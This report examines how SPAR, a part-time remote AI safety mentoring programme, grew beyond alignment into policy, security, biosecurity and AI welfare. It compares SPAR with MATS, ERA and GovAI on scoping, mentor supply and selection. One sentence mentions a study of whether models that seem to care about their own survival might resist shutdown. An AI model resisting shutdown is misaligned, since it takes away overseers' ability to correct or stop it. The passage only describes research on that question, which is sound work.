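# Does mentored research training work beyond technical AI alignment? SPAR's expansion into policy, security, biosecurity and AI welfare

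## What SPAR is and how its scope grew

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time remote programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for three-month projects on the risks of advanced AI. Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for careers in AI safety, runs it about twice a year. Most of the early projects were about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The range is now much wider. Projects listed for Spring 2026 included working out which AI capabilities the United States and China both fear, studying what a chip's radio emissions reveal about the model running on it, searching genetic data for engineered viruses, and helping write a paper on whether AI systems should have economic rights.

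Some of this work uses very different methods from alignment research. It is unclear how well a format developed around experiments on AI models suits this work, and the answer matters to anyone who might run, join or fund such a programme.

### The mentored project

In a mentored project, a newcomer, the mentee, does a bounded piece of work under an experienced person's supervision. The project is meant both to train the mentee and to contribute to the field. The closest familiar comparison is probably a master's thesis, except that the supervisor usually picks the question, several mentees may share it, and nobody gets a degree. For example, in one Spring 2026 project, Janika Schmitt of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio proposed that mentees study three to five older systems for controlling dangerous goods, such as explosives and drug precursors, and judge from them whether screening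 orders for synthetic DNA is likely to succeed.

SPAR is meant to benefit both mentors and mentees. SPAR said in 2024 that mentors get more research done and practise managing a team, while mentees find out whether the work suits them. Both finish with a piece of work they can show employers.

At the start of a round, each mentor proposes a project, and SPAR staff decide which mentors and proposals to accept. Applicants then apply to as many individual projects as they like; there is no general admission to the programme. The mentor writes the application questions, reads the answers and picks a team. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the SPAR team does not make this choice, and a mentor who likes none of the applicants can drop the project.

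For Spring 2026, SPAR took mentor applications from 5 November to 5 December and mentee applications from 17 December to 14 January. Research ran from 16 February to 16 May, and mentees worked 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR asks mentors to supervise for 2 to 10 hours a week. Its staff handle the administration, help with research expenses and require regular written reports from mentees.

The round ends with a Demo Day, a small online conference. SPAR held the Fall 2025 one on 13 December in Gather Town, a website where visitors walk around a virtual venue. Teams presented posters for an hour and a half, followed by an hour of lightning talks, then a career fair and prizes. Teams may continue their projects after the three months.

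SPAR has no common curriculum, and within broad limits its mentors set the research agenda. It can therefore expand into a new field fairly easily, once staff find perhaps a dozen people who already work there and are willing to supervise. The list of projects in a given round reflects what mentors were willing to offer, which may differ from what a field most needs. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which collects the public project lists of four programmes including SPAR, calls such projects "more like a bet than a menu". That description needs qualifying for SPAR, where a hundred or so mentors each place their own small bet.

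### From three student groups to Kairos

AI safety groups at Stanford, UC Berkeley and Georgia Tech had started SPAR by autumn 2023. *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*, an early call by Sett for a fall round, describes an inter-university programme that had hosted 18 projects in its first wave, most of them in alignment. For the second wave, the organisers said they would especially welcome governance and engineering projects. They therefore wanted to go beyond alignment almost from the start, and it was mostly the supply of mentors that changed later.

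By Summer 2024, a small team outside the student groups had taken over SPAR and opened it to non-students. That round already had a separate page for governance projects alongside the technical ones. When Kairos later launched, it announced that it would take over SPAR, which was by then on its fifth iteration. *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024), posted on 5 November 2024, gives Spring 2025 as the first round under Kairos.

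Growth since then has been fast:

- **Spring 2025.** SPAR offered 46 projects across AI safety, policy and strategy.
- **Fall 2025.** SPAR announced more than 80 projects, over 30 of them on policy. Kairos later put the round at 309 mentees in 55 countries.
- **Spring 2026.** The public list ran to 137 projects. A job advertisement from the same year, Kairos' *Head of SPAR*, speaks of more than 400 mentees and 130 mentors per round.
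- **Fall 2026.** Mentee applications closed on 18 August, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *SPAR Mentee* listing. Kairos received 6,000 of them, against 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept "well over 500 mentees".

Kairos says SPAR has grown fivefold since the takeover. Kairos itself was very small for most of that time, with three staff in January 2026. Funding is no longer the obvious limit, since Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given Kairos $50 million over two years for all its programmes. When Kairos announced the grant, it published the numbers of applicants and mentees for the Fall 2026 round, but not the number of projects or their fields. Spring 2026 is therefore the best round for examining the mix of fields.

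SPAR's stated scope widened as its numbers grew, though more gradually than the project list might suggest. For Spring 2025, SPAR invited proposals in technical AI safety, policy and governance, strategy, and security. The Fall 2025 call added the societal impacts of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as deeply as industrialisation did. For Spring 2026, SPAR invited any project that might help transformative AI go well. That call mentioned AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally and what people would owe them if so. SPAR also accepted projects in biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate or accidental biological catastrophes, for the first time.

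Biosecurity was the only area SPAR announced as new in that round. AI welfare had not appeared in the two earlier mentor calls, but SPAR did not describe it as new, and occasional AI welfare projects may well have run before under another heading.

### What the Spring 2026 round contained

When SPAR opened the Spring 2026 round to mentees, it gave the number of projects in each area. The percentages below are those numbers divided by the 137 projects on the full list.

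| Area | Projects | Share of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, evaluations and control | about 58 | 42% |
| Policy and governance | about 45 | 33% |
| Security | about 21 | 15% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 18 | 13% |
| Biosecurity | 11 | 8% |
| Philosophy of AI | 7 | 5% |
| AI welfare | 6 | 4% |

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Control research aims to keep a model safe to use even if it is misaligned. Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internals to learn how it computes its answers. Security here covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI systems, and the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

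The counts add up to 166 because many projects carry more than one label. For instance, the paper on economic rights for AI systems is labeled AI welfare, economics, societal impacts and national policy. The counts are also slightly inexact, since thirteen projects on the full list carry the biosecurity label, two more than in the announcement.

SPAR's policy projects grew from just over 30 in Fall 2025 to about 45 in Spring 2026, but their share of all projects seems to have stayed at about a third. The share falls slightly, from roughly 37% to 33%, if Fall 2025 is counted as 80-odd projects and Spring 2026 as 137. However, by the end of the Fall 2025 round SPAR was advertising a Demo Day with more than 90 projects, and its statement that Spring 2026 was about 50% larger than the round before also implies a base of around 90. On that base, policy made up about a third of both rounds. The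 main increase in share seems to have come in Fall 2025, when SPAR reported that it had "substantially increased" the proportion of policy projects.

Biosecurity and AI welfare are small by comparison, together making up about one project in eight. SPAR has run at least two rounds with a sizeable number of policy projects, but any judgement about its biosecurity or AI welfare work has to be based on a dozen projects or fewer, from the one round with a published breakdown.

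### Beyond alignment is not the same as non-technical

That table groups projects by subject and gives little information about their methods, so its rows don't separate technical from non-technical work. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. It is done mostly by experiments on models or by mathematics, and projects on other subjects can use the same methods.

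Security is the clearest case of SPAR adding a new subject while keeping a similar kind of work. All but a few of the security projects in Spring 2026 require knowledge of programming, cryptography or hardware. A mentee who builds a prototype for running a model on a machine disconnected from every network is no longer working on alignment, but the routine of writing something, running it and seeing what breaks would be familiar to any alignment researcher.

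Four of the six AI welfare projects are technical: three run experiments on language models, and one refines a statistical model that estimates the probability of consciousness in AI systems. The other two are legal and political papers. Only about four of the thirteen biosecurity projects are computational, such as a prototype for detecting unfamiliar viruses in sequencing data, and SPAR's remote format rules out almost all laboratory work. Most of the other biosecurity projects are desk research, which relies on documents, law, history, interviews and argument, without experiments or code.

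Policy and governance is also mainly desk research, though a few of its projects are technical. Some concern compute governance, the idea of regulating AI through the chips it needs, and one of those examines whether an inspector could recognise AI training on a monitored processor when the user is trying to disguise it. This is a machine-learning problem, though its purpose is to help verify a treaty. Labels can also mislead the other way. A project on a new constitutional right to AI agents that stay loyal to their users is labelled "alignment", though the work is largely legal.

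SPAR has very little engagement work, which aims to change relationships or decisions through activities such as briefing officials or consulting stakeholders. The clearest example in Spring 2026 was a Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund project to build relationships with scientists, policymakers and civil society groups around the issue of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Kairos has mostly looked for non-research talent outside SPAR. In April 2026 it argued that the field's biggest shortage had become generalists rather than researchers, and it responded mainly with a separate in-person residency and a series of workshops.

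Therefore, if SPAR trains good security engineers, that is a reason to think mentored projects carry over to new subjects, but it is almost no evidence about whether they carry over to new methods. Evidence about methods has to come from the desk research and engagement work, where mentees can't quickly test an argument by running an experiment.

### Three programmes to compare

Three other fellowships are built around mentored projects in overlapping fields. MATS is a full-time, funded research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London. It began in technical alignment and added tracks in biosecurity and in founding and field-building in Autumn 2026. ERA, also written ERA:AI, is a fellowship in Cambridge, England, for research on AI safety and governance. It also offers a fellowship on AI and biology, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's page *Mentor a SPAR Fall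 2026 Research Project*. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that runs seasonal fellowships in the UK and Washington. Each fellow works on one AI governance project "under expert guidance", according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

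## Finding mentors and fitting a project into three months

Every mentored project needs someone willing to supervise it and a question small enough for part-time beginners to answer. SPAR leaves both largely to the mentor, subject to a few conditions. Experiments on AI models meet these conditions easily, but projects that depend on other people's cooperation have more trouble.

### What SPAR asks for

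A project for Spring 2026 had to fit into three months at 5 to 20 hours a week per mentee, normally without laboratory work. SPAR also asked each mentor for a clear theory of change, an explanation of how the work would reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Project teams could apply for up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing time, which is important for training models but hardly matters for studying regulations.

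The theory-of-change condition is looser for biosecurity projects, which don't have to be about AI as long as they might help prevent or limit an AI-assisted biological attack. Almost anything that makes pandemics less likely or less deadly qualifies, including James Montavon's project at Blueprint Biosecurity on incentives for better air quality.

AI welfare fits less easily. SPAR's list of areas for mentors leaves it out, and people who study it mostly worry about harm to AI systems, while the condition concerns harm from them. Some welfare projects are still useful for safety. Evan Harris, an independent researcher, wanted to find out whether a model that seems to care about its own survival has a stable goal or is playing a role, which is also relevant to people worried about models resisting shutdown. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's tests of how AI agents respond to incentives are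 also labelled as alignment.

That case is harder to make for Rethink Priorities' statistical model of AI consciousness. A mentor could argue that mistreating enormous numbers of conscious systems would itself be a catastrophe, though this stretches the usual meaning of "risks from AI". SPAR may not have needed that argument, because in its public call for the same round it asked only that projects help transformative AI go well. SPAR was therefore using two standards at once, and it probably accepted the AI welfare projects under the broader one.

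SPAR typically wants mentors with at least the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Academics, postdocs, senior graduate students and professionals at labs may propose any project within SPAR's areas. SPAR asks junior graduate students and MATS fellows to stay close to their existing research. Anyone else needs credentials that make it very clear they can lead the project, and SPAR accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional cases.

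This standard probably works less well outside technical research. A former trade official may understand export controls far better than a PhD student does without ever having written a paper. SPAR can still admit the official based on credentials, but its staff then have to judge a profession they may not know well.

### Experiments, desk research and engagement

The short descriptions in SPAR's Spring 2026 list are enough to sort its 137 projects roughly by kind of work. The first column includes statistics, mathematics and quantitative modelling along with experiments, because in all of these a mentee can check a result without waiting for anyone else.

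| Projects | Experiments, code and modelling | Desk research | Engagement work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 137 | about 95 | about 40 | 2 |
| Biosecurity (13) | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| AI welfare (6) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A few projects could fit in other columns. Jassi Pannu's biosecurity project, on reducing the risks of AI models trained on biological data, has no stated method, so its place in the first column is a guess. Jérémy Andréoletti's series of one-page explainers for French decision makers is in the desk research column because mentees mainly write, though the explainers are meant to reach officials.

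Even allowing for some misclassification, SPAR projects centred on experiments or code outnumbered the rest by more than two to one in Spring 2026. Biosecurity is the only newer field where most of the work is not experiments or code.

### What fits into 130 hours

The Spring 2026 round lasted about 13 weeks, so a mentee who works 10 hours a week has about 130 hours, slightly more than three weeks of full-time work. SPAR's range of 5 to 20 hours a week gives totals of 65 to 260 hours. MATS says its fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, which is 400 to 480 hours at 40 hours a week. A typical SPAR mentee therefore works about a third as many hours as a MATS fellow, or fewer.

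Teams can make up some of the difference. According to an older page for mentors, SPAR allowed each project 5 to 100 hours of work a week in total, or 65 to 1,300 hours a round. However, adding people helps only if they can work in parallel, and it doesn't make a government office answer sooner.

Katherine Stansifer's project at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, fits the format about as well as any alignment project. Mentees were to refine and test methods for spotting virus-like sequences in metagenomic data, the mixed genetic sequences of everything in a sample such as sewage. The methods were meant especially for engineered pathogens that look little like natural viruses. Mentees could, for example, plant altered viral sequences in old data, run a method and count how many it catches, perhaps several times a week. A tested prototype seems realistic in three months for people who already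 know some bioinformatics. A surveillance team would still have to adopt it, but SecureBio does this kind of monitoring itself, so the mentees' supervisor already works for the likely user.

Janika Schmitt's comparison of older control regimes with DNA synthesis screening is desk research with a similarly clear scope. In screening, companies that make DNA to order check the sequences, and often the customers, before shipping. Schmitt wanted an "outside view", a forecast based on how similar efforts went rather than on the details of this one. A single mentee with 130 hours to cover three to five regimes has 26 to 43 hours for each, which is probably enough to read the main laws and a handful of evaluations and write a few pages.

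But those figures leave out the time the mentee spends learning how screening works, comparing the cases and writing the final paper. If that takes a third of the hours, about 17 hours remain per regime for five regimes, or 29 for three. Three regimes then look manageable for one person, but five look like too many. A team of three mentees has 390 hours and could cover all five, with 78 hours for each regime before the shared work. The project would still be worthwhile with fewer or more regimes, which is useful because nobody knows beforehand how fast the mentees will work.

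Most of Schmitt's material is public. Another project on the same subject, a study of DNA synthesis screening in China by Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, starts from the fact that outsiders know little about Chinese practice. A mentee who reads Chinese can find the published rules, but learning what companies do would require people inside them to talk. Franz could end up with a good account of the rules and very little on the practice, almost regardless of how many hours go into the project.

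Alex Mark, of ERA, proposed a project on enforcing SB 53, California's law on safety disclosures by developers of the most advanced AI models. Mark described it in two sentences, noting that the law takes effect on 1 January 2026 and that the state's Office of Emergency Services must now enforce it, but didn't specify a research question. Mentees started in mid-February, when the law was less than seven weeks old, so they had almost no enforcement record to study. They could still write a decent memo on what the office needs to do its job, drawing on how other agencies handle similar reports. The memo would be more useful if someone in the office told them what problems it was having, but a newcomer can't count on getting that conversation.

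In Charles Martinet's project on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, mentees were to develop a method for monitoring companies' compliance and a prototype tracker. The tracker can draw on what companies publish, and a mentee can check each entry against a document. It would miss any breach that leaves no public trace. Even so, a partial tracker is a finished product that someone else can extend, and it suits a three-month project better than unsolicited advice to an agency.

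A project on legal personhood for AI systems needs even less access. Jeff Sebo of New York University and three co-mentors planned a report on the ways the law might come to treat an AI system as a person, and what each would mean for current and near-future systems. Mentees can do this work remotely with a library login, because the sources are statutes, court decisions and philosophy. A team can finish such a survey, or at least one branch of it, in three months. The mentors also planned to predict which of these routes will set off social, legal and political disputes, and to offer strategies to decision makers. No one can check that prediction by May. How convincing readers find it will depend partly on the mentors' reputations, which lend the mentees credibility while they work on the report.

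Projects with the same goal can also differ in how well they fit into three months. SL5 (Security Level 5) is a security standard for AI data centres, intended to hold off attackers with the resources of a state. In Spring 2026, Yoav Tzfati of the SL5 Task Force recruited mentees to help develop the standard. They could draft and revise requirements in three months, but a standard matters only once data centre operators, AI companies or governments adopt it, which can take years. Luis Cosio, also of the task force, proposed building a small system that runs a model with no network connection and passes data in and out by unconventional means such as light, sound or printed paper. Mentees can test whether that system works without waiting for anyone to adopt it. It can also inform the standard, since a requirement is easier to defend once someone has shown that it can be met.

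Dan Greene's stakeholder project on mirror bacteria, at the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, is the hardest to fit into three months. In that time mentees can list the people who matter, prepare questions and hold a first set of conversations, but building relationships takes longer. If each introduction takes three weeks to arrange and leads to the next, there is time for only four in 13 weeks. The contacts are also hard to hand over when a mentee leaves, and a clumsy email from a newcomer hurts the fund's reputation.

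Greene can reduce these problems by personally making first contact and maintaining the relationships afterwards. The mentee then becomes something like an organiser's research assistant, which may well be good training but is a smaller role than the project describes. Montavon's air quality project has a more cautious plan. Its mentees first identify settings and design incentives, and only "begin" the stakeholder and policy work.

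Much of the non-technical work fits into three months, provided that mentees can get the material without anyone's permission and the project is still useful if it stops early. Many of SPAR's policy projects meet both conditions, but engagement work usually fails to meet at least one.

### Why governance mentors were scarce at MATS

MATS struggled to find governance mentors long before SPAR's policy list grew. In Winter 2022–23 it supported two researchers on AI strategy and governance, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but both declined to take scholars beyond the initial training phase. For Summer 2023, MATS approached seven possible governance and strategy mentors, and one was interested. Another attempt for Winter 2023–24 had little success.

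Before the next two rounds, MATS was limited by a lack of mentors rather than funding, so it widened its search. It contacted 25 researchers in AI governance, policy and national security, asked them to tell others, and received seven further expressions of interest. Four governance mentors joined for Summer 2024, or six counting two who worked mainly on value alignment. MATS also looked for partnerships with policy organisations and considered running a version of the programme under a different identity.

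MATS had two explanations. Other fellowships, including those of GovAI, ERA and the think tank RAND, were already working with most of the available people. Some governance researchers may also have kept away because MATS was associated with alignment, which was in its name, and with the rationalist and longtermist scene in Berkeley. Researchers who hope to advise a government department have reason to be careful about such ties.

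SPAR's experience casts some doubt on how much the name mattered. SPAR has "alignment" in its name and still found mentors for dozens of policy projects in Spring 2026, and it says it did not change its admission bar for them. This must be partly because the field had grown since 2023. But SPAR also asks much less of its mentors, who can live anywhere, give as little as two hours a week and decide after reading the applications not to take anyone.

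A light commitment also makes it easier for mentors to take part without involving their employers. Gabriel Kulp, who works at RAND, offered two security projects in a personal capacity, with a note that RAND does not endorse them. Other mentors took part on similar terms. At two hours a week, someone who already works for another fellowship can also mentor at SPAR, as Mark of ERA did. MATS' worry that the programmes were drawing on one small pool of mentors was reasonable, but the same pool can support more projects when each programme takes less of a mentor's week.

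The low price means that mentees get less of their mentor's time. SPAR mentors supervise for 2 to 10 hours a week, or 26 to 130 hours over 13 weeks, often divided among several mentees. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists the Fall 2026 mentoring role as volunteer work, so mentors have to fit it around their paid work. Limited supervision may hurt desk research more than experiments, because the main way to test an argument is to have an expert read it.

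### One mentor, six projects

The number of projects on SPAR's Spring 2026 list slightly overstates the supply of mentors, because some mentors offer several. Martinet offers six policy projects, and Franz offers four of the 13 in biosecurity. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offers four, mostly on the control of AI chips. Together, these three people account for 14 of the roughly 40 desk research projects.

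The long lists may simply give applicants a choice, though they could also mean that few people can supervise such work and those who can must do a great deal of it. If Martinet ran all six projects on SPAR's maximum of ten hours a week, each would get an hour and forty minutes, so it seems more likely that Martinet meant to see who applied and then run one or two. In one of four listings, Scher sets no topic and invites applicants to propose their own, as long as it is close to the work of Scher's team. Mentors also have good reason to list several projects because demand is very uneven. In Fall 2025, SPAR received 249 applications for its most popular project and five for its least popular.

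More than a dozen technical mentors list two projects, but hardly any list more. Daniel Tan of the Center on Long-Term Risk is on four, three of them shared with other mentors. The three busiest technical mentors or pairs account for only about nine of some 95 projects. This is partial evidence that long lists are not just a sensible hedge against uncertainty about applicants, because technical mentors face the same uncertainty and should be about as likely to have long lists.

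That suggests some scarcity in desk research, though the evidence is imperfect. A desk research project is easy to propose because it needs only a good question and a paragraph of explanation, while a technical mentor often needs code, data or an earlier result ready. The number of mentees each mentor ended up taking on would be much better evidence than the number of projects on offer.

For now, counting mentors is safer than counting projects. Garg's comparison of four fellowships, for instance, sorts listed projects and mentor streams by theme. A count like that gives Martinet's interests six times the weight of Schmitt's, even if Martinet doesn't take on six teams.

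Nine people mentor the 13 biosecurity projects, and only three of them (Franz, Schmitt and Aparupa Sengupta of the Nuclear Threat Initiative) mentor the seven that are desk research. If Franz had been too busy that spring, more than half of those seven would not have happened. The mentor pool is even thinner in AI welfare. Sebo and Toni Sims, a colleague at New York University, mentor both of the legal and policy papers, so SPAR's work on that side of the field depends largely on one university group.

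## Selecting and supervising people: SPAR, MATS, ERA and GovAI

SPAR is the only one of the four programmes that is part-time, remote and unpaid, and the only one in which mentors alone choose the participants. The MATS terms below are for Autumn 2026. The ERA and GovAI terms are for fellowships starting in January 2027 and come from ERA's *About the Fellowship* and GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* and *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*.

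| | SPAR | MATS | ERA | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Alignment, policy, security, biosecurity, AI welfare | Alignment, policy, security, biosecurity, founding and field-building | Technical AI safety, AI governance, technical AI governance | AI governance |
| Length | 3 months | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Hours | 5–20 a week | Full time | Full time | Full time |
| Place | Remote | Mainly Berkeley and London | Cambridge | London or Washington |
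| Pay | None | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | £10,000, plus travel and working-hours meals | £12,000 in London, $21,000 in Washington |
| Cohort size | Over 400 in spring 2026 | About 120 | 30 | 36 in London, 16 in Washington |
| Who sets the project | Mentor | Mentor, fellow or both | Fellow, with ERA's help | Fellow, or a host organisation |
| Who selects | Mentor | MATS, then mentors | ERA | GovAI |

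The cohort sizes for ERA and GovAI are counts of published profiles. ERA's figure, from its *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, is the oldest in the table. GovAI's figures are for London in winter 2026 and Washington in summer 2026, and the Washington figure comes from GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

### Who gets a place

SPAR mentors typically look for coding and machine-learning skills in applicants for technical projects, and for good writing in applicants for policy projects. SPAR advises technical applicants to take ARENA, a machine-learning course for people entering AI safety, and to replicate published papers. It advises policy applicants to build up writing samples, such as by choosing an AI policy topic for a class paper or starting a blog. Preparing alone is harder for policy projects, because applicants can check a replication against the original paper but may not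 notice when their own blog post gets export control law wrong.

In Fall 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two SPAR projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR concludes that people should apply to many projects, which is sensible when an extra application takes an hour or two. However, people who send ten applications are probably keener and qualified for more projects than those who send one.

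Extra applications also seem to help less than the first. If we take the middle of each range and treat applications as independent, each application has about a 9% chance of success in the lowest group and 5% in the other two. Either people apply to their best match first, or mentors tend to want the same applicants.

SPAR doesn't split these rates by field, so they don't show whether policy applicants do better or worse than technical ones. The rates are probably also out of date. Kairos's numbers for Fall 2026 work out to roughly one place for every eleven applications.

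GovAI is far more selective. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 18,000 applications and 81 seasonal fellows in 2025, about one fellow for every 220 applications, though the director's note in the same document gives 74 fellows. Applicants submit a written application, and some then take a 20-minute abstract reasoning test. The next stages are a paid work test, an interview and reference checks. ERA asks for short essays that take about two hours, interviews roughly the top 20% of applicants, and invites its favourites to a second, shorter interview.

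These programmes therefore train rather different people. ERA's governance fellows in Summer 2025 included a former American diplomat, a lobbyist with over eight years' experience of EU regulation and a nuclear safeguards specialist who had worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Two of ERA's technical fellows had already done SPAR. If ERA's governance fellows write better papers than SPAR's mentees, much of the difference may have existed before either programme began.

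SPAR's method has a clear advantage in new fields, because a biosecurity mentor can recognise a good biosecurity applicant when SPAR's staff might not. But it can take a lot of the mentor's time. SPAR's most popular Fall 2025 project received 249 applications, and spending five minutes on each would take a mentor about 21 hours before any supervision starts. MATS used to have each group of mentors review its own applicants, but it centralised the first review for Summer 2026.

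### How well MATS scored policy applicants

An analysis of that change, MATS (2026), includes a test of the scores given to policy applicants. Someone working for MATS almost certainly wrote it, so MATS was probably assessing its own rubric. The analysis names no author and is not on MATS's main website, but it uses five cohorts of internal data, and MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* calls the earlier MATS process "what we had before".

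About 2,200 people applied for Summer 2026. A language model removed those who clearly fell short, and language models then scored the rest against a rubric. Finally, the mentors of each stream (one mentor, or a few with a shared agenda) reviewed its applicants and ranked the ones they wanted.

MATS based 50% of a technical applicant's score on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. On its two policy tracks (policy and strategy, and technical governance), it scored analytical communication instead of technical execution. It also adjusted the research score separately for how relevant the applicant's experience was to policy and to technical work.

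MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* examines whether applicants with higher scores were more likely to be on a stream's ranked list. It uses AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Applicants | AUC | 95% interval |
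|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and strategy, total | 445 | 0.71 | 0.58–0.81 |
| Technical governance, total | 373 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 |
| Research skills alone | 423 | 0.79 | 0.73–0.85 |
| Analytical communication alone | 423 | 0.66 | 0.57–0.74 |
| Soft skills alone | 423 | 0.61 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Writing work test | 82 | 0.53 | 0.38–0.69 |

On the policy and strategy track, the total score ranked the wrong person higher in about three pairs out of ten. The technical score did so in just under two out of ten, with an AUC of about 0.82. MATS judged the policy rubric "broadly fine", and the scores seem to give some indication of whom mentors want. But the estimates are imprecise because streams ranked only 30 of the 445 policy and strategy applicants and 25 of the 373 in technical governance, with some people in both groups.

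MATS also concluded that analytical communication predicted mentors' choices about as well as research skills did, but its own figures contradict this. Research skills alone predicted those choices better than either total score. The comparison is rough because the groups of applicants differ somewhat, but the other components of the total scores may have added more noise than information. The document is also carelessly written in places, giving the number of technical governance applicants as about 250 in one passage and 373 in another.

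A bigger problem is that the scores may have helped produce the result they were supposed to predict. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the total score decided who went forward to the streams. If that applied fully to the policy tracks, mentors never saw many of the low scorers and so could not have ranked them. This makes it hard to interpret the striking finding that none of the 91 applicants with low research-skills scores ended up on a list.

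Being on a list is also different from doing good work. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* says the right benchmark is how mentors rate fellows during the programme, but no such ratings existed yet for Summer 2026.

MATS's writing test did little better than chance, which raises some doubt about the work test GovAI uses in its second round. But only 82 people took the MATS test, and they took it late in the process, when most of the weaker applicants had already gone. GovAI's test may also be quite different. I'd put little weight on this result.

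For SPAR, the analysis supports at most using a central score as a first filter for mentors with hundreds of applications. Those mentors would still make the final choice.

### Who chooses the question

SPAR starts from a mentor's project, while ERA accepts people first, then helps them develop project ideas and matches them with mentors. GovAI gives each fellow a supervisor and two weeks to explore the field before settling on a proposal. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes fellows as doing a research project "of their choice", and GovAI still advertises its Research Track with that phrase.

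Those two weeks are about 80 hours of full-time work, more than half of what a typical SPAR mentee has for the whole round. Copying GovAI's arrangement would use up most of SPAR's research time, which is a good practical reason for mentors to set the projects.

The drawback is greatest in desk research, where choosing the question is much of the skill. A good question matters to someone, can be answered from material the researcher can get, and doesn't already have a good answer. Experimenters need to choose well too, but they often discover a bad choice within days, when the code runs and nothing interesting happens. A policy researcher with a bad question can still complete a well-presented 30-page paper that nobody needs. Doctoral training often follows the same division, with laboratory students commonly taking a problem from their supervisor's programme and history students more likely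 to find their own.

In Schmitt's SPAR project on DNA synthesis screening, for instance, the mentor had already contributed the most important idea, that older control regimes might help predict whether screening will work. The mentees still have to choose cases, judge evidence and write clearly, but they could do all of that well and finish with little idea how to come up with another such project.

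Choosing a question alone is hard for a newcomer, though, and easier for people with relevant knowledge from earlier work. The former IAEA employee at ERA studied how the agency's verification tools might apply to AI. Another fellow, who had worked on compute policy and export controls, looked at whether private citizens could help enforce those controls by suing on the government's behalf. A recent graduate with no such background might well spend the two weeks reading and then pick a topic from the news.

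GovAI partly deals with this through selection. One of its criteria is "judgement", which includes being able to prioritise between research directions and sense which are feasible. It therefore looks for some of the skill that self-chosen projects are meant to develop. SPAR takes many more beginners and can't count on them already having that skill.

MATS offers options in between. Some of its policy mentors assign a project, while others offer a list or talk through ideas with the fellow, according to the MATS policy track page. One stream, on how people could lose economic power to AI, asks applicants either to narrow one of three projects to a more specific question or to propose their own. The mentors must approve the result. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, also has research fellows scope a question with a supervisor in the first weeks, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

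This middle course would probably suit SPAR's desk research best. A mentor could set the topic and the kind of evidence, then have each mentee write two or three possible questions in the first week and explain which one to drop. That would take perhaps ten hours and give mentees some practice at choosing questions, with less risk of a wasted round. Mentees on the same SPAR team could also criticise each other's questions. At ERA in Summer 2025, all 21 fellows on the two governance tracks had their own projects, while four of the nine technical fellows worked in pairs.

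GovAI itself has moved towards assigned projects for engagement work. It started an Applied Track in Summer 2026 because the field needed more operations and communications staff, managers and people who work with policymakers. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* says that GovAI or partner organisations pitch the projects. Partners in the first round included the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Past projects have included organising a series of events and writing memos for policy still being made.

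An assigned project makes sense here because the host organisation already has the contacts and a use for the work. The host can also maintain the relationships after the fellow leaves, which is the main difficulty with a project like Greene's on mirror bacteria. SPAR could do the same by accepting engagement projects only from organisations that commit to continuing them.

### Remote work and residence

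SPAR's format is open to people who can't leave a job, a family or a country for ten weeks. This may matter more outside technical research, since many people with useful knowledge of regulation or public health are mid-career. Of the residential programmes, MATS considers remote participation for exceptional candidates, and GovAI sometimes adjusts its terms for senior people. GovAI sponsors visas for London but not for Washington, where fellows must already have the right to work in the United States.

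Pay makes it easier for people who can move to take part. ERA and GovAI's London fellowship both pay about £1,000 a week, and MATS pays about $11,500 over ten weeks, plus housing and meals. SPAR's mentees need another income, which most can keep if they spend ten hours a week on SPAR, but fewer can at twenty.

Fellows who live near the programme don't necessarily get much more time with their mentor. One MATS policy mentor, who works on verifying compliance with AI agreements, is based in Washington and meets fellows online for about an hour a week. The mentor of another stream offers two half-hour calls a week and expects work to comment on each week. A SPAR mentor who supervises for two hours a week could match that for one or two mentees.

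Residence mostly adds contact with other people. GovAI fellows present unfinished work to each other, attend weekly seminars and get help from research managers. ERA also provides research managers and says it usually holds more than 30 events during a fellowship. In desk research, a nearby colleague who points out that an argument makes no sense can save a week of work. SPAR could reproduce some of this online at almost no cost by having policy teams swap drafts halfway through the round.

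Contacts are harder to reproduce remotely. Someone who wants to work in American policy gains more from three months in Washington than from video calls. GovAI may let people who already work in Washington policy do the fellowship part-time, at reduced pay, which suggests that it values presence there more than full-time hours. A remote mentee in AI welfare probably loses less, because that field has no comparable hub.

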